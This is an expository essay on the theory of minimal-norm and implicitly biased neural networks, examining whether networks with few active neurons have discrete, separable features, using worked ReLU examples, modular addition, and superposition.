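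Sharing neurons between outputs can change which directions a network uses. For example, if a network has one input with a penalized bias, and its only output has target 2 at both x = −1.5 and x = 1.5, the minimal-norm solution is a single constant neuron of norm 2. A second output with targets −2 and 2 needs two neurons facing outward, along (−1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), which the first output can also use. The shared pair has a norm of 3.14, while keeping the constant neuron for the first output would bring the total to 4.22. A vector version of the dual certificate confirms that 3.14 is the minimum. The first output at x = 0 is now 1.23 instead of 2, although its data haven't changed.

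Shenouda and colleagues trained networks of 150 neurons to fit 50 points, each with three outputs generated by a random five-neuron network. Weight decay left five active neurons, each shared by all three outputs. An ℓ1 penalty on individual weights left 85, with little sharing, and training without a penalty left 130.

Fitting n data points with D outputs means matching nD numbers, so Carathéodory's theorem alone gives a solution with at most nD + 1 atoms. The paper improves this to nD or n², whichever is smaller. The n² bound doesn't depend on D because each output vector v only needs to lie in the span of the n fitted vectors. Removing any component outside that span shortens v without changing the fit. For ten points and 1,000 outputs, the bound falls from 10,001 atoms to 100.

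The stronger theorem, that every minimal-norm ReLU network has finitely many atoms, fails with two outputs. Suppose the data points are x = ½ and x = 2, and the targets for the two outputs are x and the constant 1. A neuron along (1, 0) can produce the first output and one along (0, 1) the second, for a total norm of 2, which is minimal. Neurons along (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96), each with an output vector equal to its direction, also fit both points exactly with a total norm of 2. The same is true of any rotation of the original pair by up to 26.6° either way, because both neurons stay active at both points. Averaging all these networks gives a minimal-norm solution with a continuum of directions.

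The merging argument fails because two neurons with the same activation pattern but different output vectors can't be merged into one. The norm is also the same for the original pair, in which each neuron contributes to one output, and for the rotated pairs, in which both neurons contribute to both outputs.

Shenouda and colleagues also prove a bound on the width of individual layers in deep networks. If a network minimizes its loss plus weight decay, any ReLU layer can be replaced by one with at most r·s neurons, where r is the rank of the neurons' activations on the training data and s is the rank of the layer's outputs. The replacement can be found by solving a convex problem for the least-norm output weights that reproduce the layer's outputs.

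They tried this on two image classifiers already trained with weight decay, which had made smaller layers possible without producing them. In VGG-19, the last hidden layer shrank from 512 neurons to 99, in line with a bound of about 100, and test accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%. In AlexNet, the last hidden layer shrank from 4,096 neurons to 555. The network's sum of squared weights also fell by 16% with almost no change in the loss, so the original training had not reached a minimum of its own objective.

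### More layers

With two hidden layers, each neuron in the second layer applies σ to a function g that the first layer computes. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) take the one-hidden-layer functions g whose norm is at most 1 and treat each σ(g) as an atom of the next layer. They define the new norm of a function as the least total weight on these atoms needed to represent it. Repeating the construction adds further layers. For a ReLU network, this norm is at most the deep version of the path norm, which is the sum over all input-to-output paths of the product of the absolute weights along each path.

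A single atom can now contain many neurons. For example, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has an infinite norm with one hidden layer, but with two hidden layers it is a single atom of size at most 5. Its g is 1 − σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂), so the network has five neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Since g can also be the limit of ever wider networks, a function with one atom in its last layer may have infinitely many neurons in the layers below.

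Nakhleh and Nowak prove that some minimal-norm solution has finite width in every layer. The bound for the last hidden layer is n neurons, as in the scalar representer theorem, and it grows by a factor of n with each layer further down. This factor makes sense because each neuron's g has to be right only at the n data points, and at most n neurons in the layer below are enough for that. For ten points and three hidden layers, the bounds are 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, from the last hidden layer to the first.

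The paper leaves open whether these bounds can be improved, but it explains why its norm doesn't remove whole neurons. Ten upper neurons can take input from one lower neuron or from ten identical copies of it, and the sum over paths is the same. The norm therefore favors few incoming connections per neuron, but not few neurons per layer.

An earlier theorem by Parhi and Nowak often gives narrower layers, but it uses a different penalty, the sum of one variation norm per layer, and fixes in advance how many numbers, d, each layer passes to the next. For n data points, some solution then has at most n·d neurons in every layer, plus skip connections. With ten points and d = 20, the bound is 200 neurons per layer. To prove the bound, they take an optimal network and record the vectors it passes between layers for each data point. Each layer must be a minimal-norm fit to those vectors, so the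 theorem for one hidden layer applies to each in turn. However, their norm has a separate term for each output, so sharing neurons between outputs doesn't reduce it, and some solution has neurons that each feed only one output.

Neither norm equals the weight decay penalty in a deep network. Multiplying all the weights of a network with L layers of weights by c multiplies its output by c^L but the penalty by only c². Doubling a function therefore doubles the penalty when L = 2 but multiplies it by only 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59 when L = 3, whereas any norm must double. Nakhleh and Nowak show that a small sum of squared weights guarantees a small value of their norm, but the second premise of the argument relies on an exact equivalence between weight decay and a norm, which holds only for one hidden layer.

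Depth also lets a few neurons produce many bends. Two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Five such layers in succession use ten neurons and produce a zigzag with 32 straight pieces of slope ±32. In a network with one hidden layer and unpenalized biases, the zigzag's norm is at least 1,984, because each of its 31 bends changes the slope by 64. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with one input, adding any number of layers lowers the norm by at most a fixed factor. The zigzag needs few neurons but large weights, so a preference for small norm would disfavor it at any depth.

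### The optimizer determines the margin

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring the length of a step differently gives other methods, known collectively as steepest descent. For a linear classifier with one training point, (1, 2) with label +1, three of them starting from zero lead to three different solutions:

| Method | What a step changes | Measure of size | Direction reached |
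|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | each weight in proportion to its gradient | sum of squares | (1, 2) |
| Sign descent | every weight by the same amount | largest weight | (1, 1) |
| Coordinate descent | only the weight with the largest gradient | sum of absolute values | (0, 1) |

In each case, the direction reached has the largest margin for weights of a given size, by that method's own measure.

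In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extend this to homogeneous networks, under essentially the same assumptions as Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow. Once the network classifies all the data correctly, a smoothed margin, normalized by the method's own measure of size, never decreases. Every limit point of the parameters' direction is then the direction of a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and does not show that the direction converges.

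Whether an optimizer favors few active neurons depends on which norm of the weights it keeps small. For gradient descent this is the Euclidean norm, which stays the same when a neuron is split into rescaled copies that together compute the same function. For sign descent it is the size of the largest weight. Splitting a neuron into four such copies halves its weights and can lower this norm, so sign descent's bias does not favor leaving neurons unused.

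Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, which makes it similar to sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues describe two seemingly conflicting results. Wang and colleagues proved that on homogeneous networks Adam maximizes the same margin as gradient descent, while Zhang and colleagues found that on linear models it maximizes the margin of sign descent. The results differ because Wang and colleagues included the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for numerical stability, and Zhang and colleagues left it out. As the loss goes to zero, the gradients eventually become much smaller than this constant, so Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues consider leaving the constant out arguably closer to real training runs, which stop long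 before that point. They still call Adam's implicit bias in deep networks poorly understood.

If the loss includes an explicit penalty, its minimizers don't depend on the optimizer. The choice of margin therefore matters most for training without a penalty, which is the case in the first premise.

### Sparse or dense by choice of geometry

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study another family of methods, in which a weight's speed depends on its current size. Mirror flow replaces the equation for gradient flow with

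d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇L(θ),

where R is a convex function called the mirror potential. Choosing R = ½‖θ‖² gives gradient flow back. With a potential called the hyperbolic entropy, each weight θᵢ moves at √(θᵢ² + λ) times its gradient, where λ is a smoothing parameter, not a penalty strength. Large weights therefore move faster and pull ahead. (The earlier toy model with coefficients p² − q² follows the same kind of equation.) With a cubic potential, each weight's gradient is instead divided by 2|θᵢ| + λ, so large weights slow down and small ones can catch up.

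For two-layer networks, Jacobs and Montúfar show that the margin problem amounts to minimizing

Σⱼ |cⱼ|^(α/2),

where cⱼ is the neuron's size and α is 1 for the hyperbolic entropy, 2 for gradient flow and 3 for the cubic potential. A neuron of size 4 and its replacement by four copies of size 1 then compare as follows:

| α | One neuron of size 4 | Four copies of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
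| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

The hyperbolic entropy thus favours fewer active neurons and the cubic potential favours more. As with gradient flow, the theorems guarantee only KKT points, and how easily an unused neuron can improve such a point depends on α. Giving an unused neuron weights of a small size ε changes the output by about ε². With α = 3 the penalty is of order ε³, so activating any neuron that could improve the fit is worthwhile. With α = 2 the penalty is also of order ε², and the certificate determines whether activating the neuron helps. With α = 1 the penalty is of order ε, which outweighs the benefit when ε is small. A sparse solution that misses a better direction can then remain a local optimum however many unused neurons the network has.

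In their main experiment, networks of 100 hidden neurons learned from data generated by a three-neuron network. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weight on a few neurons aligned with the three generating directions. With the cubic potential, all the active neurons learned those directions too, but many more neurons were active. A "dense" network in their sense therefore has many active neurons, but its effective width can still be small.

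For α other than 2, a neuron's measured size also depends on the coordinate axes. Under α = 1, a unit vector along an axis has size 1, while one halfway between two axes has size √2. Rotating the data can therefore change which directions the network learns relative to the data, so those directions partly depend on how the inputs are encoded.

The preference can also take impractically long to appear, and until it does, the method behaves much like gradient descent. For the hyperbolic entropy with n parameters, the paper estimates that this takes time of order exp((√λ·n)^L). With 1,000 parameters and L = 2, this is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, for λ = 10⁻⁴, but only e for λ = 10⁻⁶. In the paper's experiments with the image classifier VGG-16, λ likewise had to be small to change the distribution of weights. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy, and removing small weights reduced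 the resulting network's accuracy less.

### Networks that are not exactly homogeneous

The margin theorems above require exact homogeneity, and skip connections and biases in later layers break it. Jacobs and Montúfar credit Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) with extending the results for gradient descent to non-homogeneous deep networks.

A scaling argument makes such an extension plausible. In a two-layer ReLU network with a skip connection, the linear part grows more slowly with the parameters than the ReLU part. The linear part's share of the output therefore shrinks toward zero during training, and the network becomes nearly homogeneous.

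The same argument suggests that the limit solves the margin problem for the network without its skip connection. If so, the extension doesn't help rule out the suboptimal KKT points on the line. Drabik and colleagues could rule them out only because their margin problem kept the linear term.

### A toy transformer

Direct evidence from transformers, the architecture of large language models, is scarce. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* reports one comparison, on a small transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. The input is a sequence of nine numbers. Two adjacent numbers, each from 1 to 4, specify two shifts, and the model must apply both to the number just before them. The researchers kept two of the 16 possible pairs out of training. They trained the model twice from the same initial weights, once with a weight decay coefficient of 0.8 and once with no weight decay.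 Both runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step.

The query and key matrices determine how much each position attends to the others. With weight decay, these matrices shrank and many of their rows lined up with one another. The model trained with weight decay was also substantially more accurate on the two unseen pairs.

However, the rows of these matrices are not ReLU neurons, and their directions are partly arbitrary. Attention depends only on inner products between queries and keys, so rotating both in the same way changes neither the model's output nor the sum of squared weights. The rotation mixes the rows and can break up groups that point in different directions, so a squared penalty alone can't explain why rows would form such groups. AdamW may have contributed, since it treats each weight separately.

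The model has about 2.2 million parameters, roughly 3,600 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, and a vocabulary of 120 tokens. Its task also has an exact rule that a few components could implement, unlike most of what a language model learns from text. The authors say a theory of these dynamics for transformers remains an open problem.

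## Whether few neurons means discrete, separable features

The fourth premise is that a trained network's neuron directions are its features. For these features to be discrete and separable, there must be finitely many with gaps between them, and we must be able to change each one without changing the others.

A finite effective width doesn't guarantee that features are discrete or separable. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, the four neurons σ(x₁), σ(−x₁), σ(x₂) and σ(−x₂), and 360 outputs. Output k is x₁cos k° + x₂sin k°, the input's component along the direction at k degrees. The four neurons can compute every output because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. The neuron directions are 90° apart, but the network computes 360 properties that each differ only slightly from the next, and adding outputs would bring them as close together as we like. We also can't change the properties one at a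 time through the neurons, since deleting σ(x₁) affects every output except those at 90° and 270°.

### Modular addition, the most favourable case

The best support for the premise comes from a small arithmetic task, adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 71, for example, 50 + 30 gives 9. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied bias-free networks for this task with one output for each possible answer. Their neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For inputs a and b, a neuron adds

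(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights each.

They measured the margin relative to the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's output in these networks scales with the cube of its weights, so the sum of cubes measures the total size of the neurons, as the variation norm does for ReLUs. Splitting a neuron into smaller copies with the same total output again leaves the norm unchanged.

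Suppose the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the data include all p² pairs of inputs. Morwani and colleagues proved that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron carries a single frequency ζ:

u(a) = λcos(2πζa/p + θᵤ),

and v and w are waves of the same frequency and height, with phases that satisfy θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. For p = 71, the theorem needs 280 neurons and gives 35 frequencies.

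The proof works much like a dual certificate. It weights every input pair equally and shows which neurons add most to the average margin. A neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies of the product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and w, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. A frequency with a share s of that sum of squares can contribute at most s^(3/2), so a neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency. Two frequencies with half the sum of squares each contribute at most 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.71, compared with 1 for a single frequency.

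Morwani and colleagues also construct a network with 2p² neurons that gets every answer right without single-frequency neurons. It memorizes each input pair separately and spreads its weights evenly over all frequencies, but its margin is smaller than that of the single-frequency network.

In their experiments, 500 squaring neurons trained with an L2,3 penalty approached the predicted margin, and each neuron had nearly all of its power at one frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner pattern in a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, where every neuron had one dominant frequency and the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn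 Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons in a generalized version of the task, with all frequencies about equally common.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with a single ReLU neuron that training switches off for every input, leaving its weights spread equally over all frequencies. This is a weak counterexample because a neuron that never fires isn't computing a feature, and a width of 1 is far below what the margin theorem requires.

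### The unit is a frequency, not a neuron

No neuron in these networks can do the addition by itself. Write ω for 2πζ/p and take a squaring neuron whose two input waves have the same phase φ. Its contribution to the score of answer c works out as

2cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + cos(ωc + 2φ) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The second favours the same answers whatever the inputs are, and it is twice as large. With three neurons at phases 0°, 120° and 240°, the second and third terms cancel and the first adds up. If we delete one of the three neurons, the second term no longer cancels, and its total is as large as that of the first.

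He and colleagues found that the neurons sharing a frequency spread their phases almost evenly, and they compare the result to a majority vote. Morwani and colleagues use a network with eight neurons per frequency in their proof, which also removes the dependence on a − b, but they don't show that eight is the minimum.

A frequency is therefore the natural candidate for a feature. There are 35 frequencies for p = 71, so the features are discrete, but the neuron directions needn't be. The theorem only requires that the phases add up, and an infinitely wide network with neurons at every phase also attains the largest margin. In the best case for premise 4, the small number of features therefore doesn't come from having few neuron directions.

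In the eight-neuron construction, we can change each frequency without disturbing the others, but deleting one doesn't take away any identifiable ability. The scores are a sum of 35 cosines, one for each frequency. If each cosine has height 1, the right answer scores 35.5 higher than any other. Removing all the neurons of one frequency reduces this margin to about 33.5, and the network still gets every sum right. Keeping only one frequency also gives the right answer every time, but with a margin of 0.004. All 35 frequencies use the same method, and combining them makes the network much more reliable.

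Another task in Morwani and colleagues' paper separates features less neatly. The label is the product of k relevant bits, each +1 or −1, hidden among n bits. The maximum-margin neurons ignore the irrelevant bits and give all the relevant ones weights of equal size. For k = 2, the network can use the identity

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

Both neurons mix the two bits, and neither computes their product. Margin maximization selects the relevant inputs but does not give each its own neuron.

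The modular addition theorem can support the inference, provided that the task has an exact symmetry, the training data respect it, and we have a rule for grouping neurons. For modular addition, we group them by frequency. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for other finite groups, with irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of a group's symmetries, in place of frequencies. Most data sets don't have a symmetry that we can use to group the neurons.

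### A continuum that looks discrete in a sample

The distance from the origin in the plane, ‖x‖, has a finite variation norm, as *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* (2020) notes for the Euclidean norm in general. To see this, average a ReLU neuron over all directions. If u(θ) is the unit vector at angle θ, then

‖x‖ = ½ ∫ σ(u(θ)·x) dθ,

with θ running over the full circle. The total weight is ½ · 2π = π. No other choice of neurons has less, because Ongie and colleagues prove that, up to a linear part and the way each neuron faces, only one measure represents a given function on the whole plane. The same result means that any network for ‖x‖ needs neurons along every orientation.

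A finite network can't equal ‖x‖ because it consists of finitely many flat pieces, whereas the surface of a cone curves everywhere around its axis. It can come close, though. Twelve evenly spaced neurons match ‖x‖ to within 1.7%, and a hundred to within 0.025%. (Some curved functions are out of reach even for infinite width. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, show that the distance from a curved line, such as a circle, has an infinite norm.)

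Now sample this function at n evenly spaced points on the unit circle, where every target is 1, and look for the minimal-norm fit without biases. (With biases, a single constant neuron would fit.) The finiteness theorem still applies. If n is twice an odd number, giving each point the weight sin(π/n) produces a dual certificate that reaches 1 exactly at the n directions of the data points. The least norm is therefore n·sin(π/n), and the solutions can be worked out in full:

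| Data points | Least norm | Neuron directions in a minimal-norm fit | Largest error on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0902 | 5 to 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 3.1395 | 25 to 50 | 0.20% |
| 250 | 3.1415 | 125 to 250 | 0.008% |

For each n, all the minimal-norm fits are the same function on the whole plane, so even this function doesn't determine the number of directions. As the sample grows, the norm approaches π and the directions fill the circle. Someone who trained on ten points and found five tight groups of neurons might report five features, but the groups come from the sample, and the function behind the data treats every direction alike.

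This fits Liang and colleagues' bound, which depends on the training inputs but not on the targets. A useful check is to retrain with more data, because directions that stay the same are probably features of the target function. In this example, more data increases the number of directions.

The inference has a better chance when the target really is a small network with well-separated neurons. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, prove that an algorithm can then find the original weights exactly. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and most of the first-layer weights are zero. The proof needs two conditions on the neurons:

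- Each neuron is on for at least a fixed fraction of the data.
- Any two neurons disagree, with one on and the other off, on at least a fixed fraction of the data.

The second condition determines what "well-separated" must mean here. Two neurons 1.44° apart, like neighbours among 250 evenly spaced ones, have different activation states (one active, the other inactive) on only 0.8% of Gaussian inputs.

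The guarantee also requires the number of examples to exceed the fourth power of the number of nonzero weights, so ten nonzero weights call for more than 10,000 examples. It applies to an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding, not to ordinary training. The algorithm works with a fixed list of activation patterns and sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step. The theorem therefore shows that the data contain enough information to identify the neurons, but not that gradient descent would find them.

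### When sparse features fit worse

A sparse solution may describe the task poorly even if it describes the network well. In the ten-point example, the minimal-norm fit is off by up to 4.9% between the data points. The kernel method, which trains only the output weights, fits the same ten points with an error of at most 0.04% on the circle. Neurons that stay spread out suit a smooth target, and gathering them around a few directions adds corners that the target doesn't have.

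*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* makes a general version of this argument to explain why, in image classification, learning features helps modern architectures but hurts fully connected networks trained on the same images. The researchers propose that feature learning makes the representation sparser, which is harmful when the target is constant or varies smoothly along some directions of the input space. They computed how the error falls with the number of training examples for random smooth functions on a sphere, and methods that don't learn features did better, even with many input dimensions.

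For images, they found that feature learning can make the trained function sparser and less smooth. A good classifier should barely change its output when someone stretches or bends an image slightly, and earlier work had linked this kind of smoothness to accuracy. They consider the loss of smoothness a plausible cause of the worse performance, a more cautious claim than the one for the sphere.

None of this directly contradicts premise 4, since a network can have discrete features and still predict badly. But it does weaken the case for concluding that a task has a few parts because we found a few directions in a network. That conclusion requires the target to depend on a few directions and to bend sharply along them. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, where the labels depended on only two input coordinates, training both layers beat the kernel method.

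### One function, several lists of neurons

A function of one input can come from two networks with no neuron direction in common, as an earlier example showed, and the same happens with more inputs. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three neurons:

σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

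At (3, 0), the first line gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −5 and the second gives 0 + 4 + 1 − 10 = −5. The two networks agree on every input, but each neuron on the second line is the reverse of one on the first, so they have no directions in common. For example, one neuron is on where x₁ is below −1, and its replacement is on where x₁ is above −1. Describing the neurons in words would therefore give opposite descriptions of the same function.

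Reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term and a constant. The three input vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to zero, so when all three neurons are reversed, the linear terms cancel and the output bias absorbs the constants. Reversing a neuron doesn't change its norm, so minimizing the norm doesn't help choose between the two versions.

Ramakrishnan proves that a two-layer network's list of neurons can't fail to be unique in any other way, apart from obvious redundancies such as reordering or rescaling neurons, splitting one into copies, or including neurons that contribute nothing or only a constant. The list is therefore unique for a given width when no two active neurons bend along the same boundary and no group of neurons has vectors aⱼwⱼ (leaving out the biases) that add up to zero. Almost any small change to the weights restores both conditions,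 and Ramakrishnan shows that the parameters with a unique list are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to those of any network.

Trained networks aren't random, though, and fitting some targets requires this kind of cancellation, as with the linear target of Tsikouras and colleagues. Two neurons can fit that target exactly in only one way, up to order and rescaling, but four or more can do so in infinitely many ways. The extra width that the convergence theorems rely on therefore makes the neurons ambiguous here.

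Infinitely wide networks can represent the same function in more ways if we only consider inputs in a bounded region. E and Wojtowytsch point out that x₁² + x₂² on the unit disc can be represented by neurons along the two coordinate axes, along any other pair of perpendicular axes, or spread evenly over all directions. Someone who saw only the first network would conclude that it had learned x₁ and x₂ as separate features.

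For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a whole region of parameter space in which the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling. But they also construct regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute it. So pruning a deep network until no more neurons can be removed doesn't guarantee that the remaining neurons are the only ones that could compute its function.

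The usual way to defend the inference from few neurons to discrete, separable features is to count boundaries instead of directions, treating a neuron and its reverse as the same feature. This works for two-layer networks if every neuron has its own boundary and we know the function everywhere, since networks with different boundaries can agree on the data. But counting boundaries discards which side each neuron responds to, which matters for interpretation.

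### More features than neurons

A few neurons can also represent a larger number of features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied toy models that had to store features in fewer hidden dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the models kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the models stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. For example, five features in two dimensions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition works because overlapping features interfere only when they occur together, which is rare if the features are sparse.

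The same thing can happen with two ReLU neurons. Suppose exactly one of five features is present at a time, and the network must identify it. The features are assigned the angles 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°, and the two neurons output the cosine and sine of the present feature's angle. If each feature's score is the inner product of these outputs with its own cosine and sine, the correct feature always scores highest, by at least 1 − cos 22.5° ≈ 0.076. Deleting either neuron leaves the network able to reliably recognize only one feature, so the effective width is 2. But each neuron responds to four of the five features, so neither represents a single feature.

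Margin maximization works against superposition in this example. After recentring the scores, the two-neuron network needs a norm of about 34 to reach a margin of 1, while five separate neurons, one per feature, need only √20 ≈ 4.47. That is the minimum for any width, again leaving out biases, and every minimal-norm network has neurons along these five directions only. This is because, with all five inputs weighted equally, a neuron adds most to the average margin per unit of norm when it responds to just one input.

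Minimizing the norm can mix features even in a network wide enough to give each feature its own neuron. This happens in the merging step of the finiteness proof. If x₁ and x₂ are two meaningful properties, the neuron that replaces σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) responds to their sum, and the norm is lower precisely because the network no longer represents them separately. In networks with several outputs, sharing neurons between outputs can also lower the norm.

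The defence therefore requires both enough width and data in which the features vary separately. The five-feature example meets the second condition perfectly, since its features never occur together. In ordinary text, many properties of a word tend to occur together.

Recent work on language models doesn't settle whether few neurons means separable features. In 2026, Arora and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues found short lists of neurons. Each list accounts for one behaviour, but its neurons could take part in many others. To show that a neuron is a separate feature, one would have to change it and check that the model's other behaviours stay the same.

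### Features that form a circle

Some properties have no natural list of values. An angle or a time of day varies continuously and returns to its starting point, so a circle represents it better than a list of separate directions. Networks use circles even for whole numbers, as in modular addition, where each frequency places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle and adding a number becomes a rotation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses how networks of squaring neurons learn such frequencies one after another, and cites studies that found similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

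Suppose a model stores the last digit d of a number as the point (cos 36°d, sin 36°d), so that adding 3 rotates the point by 108°. This representation uses two dimensions, but neither coordinate is a feature in its own right. If we delete the first coordinate, 1 becomes indistinguishable from 4, and 2 from 3, and the ten digits collapse into five pairs. Choosing different axes in the same plane would produce different pairs, but the digits would still lie on the same circle.

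Treating the whole circle as one feature is a reasonable answer, and grouping neurons by frequency does this for modular addition. The features are then discrete, even though their values aren't. However, this departs from premise 4, where each direction counts as a separate feature. It also requires finding the plane that contains the circle, and a list of neuron directions doesn't show which of them belong together.

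Separability also requires different circles to lie in independent planes. Suppose a model stores the last digit on one circle and the tens digit on another. With four dimensions, each circle can have its own independent plane, and we can change one digit without affecting the other. With only three dimensions, the planes must share at least one direction, and removing that direction damages both digits. In modular addition, the maximum-margin theorem rules out this mixing by showing that each neuron uses only one frequency. The theorem relies on the task treating all the numbers from 0 to p − 1 alike, a symmetry that the numbers in ordinary text don't have.
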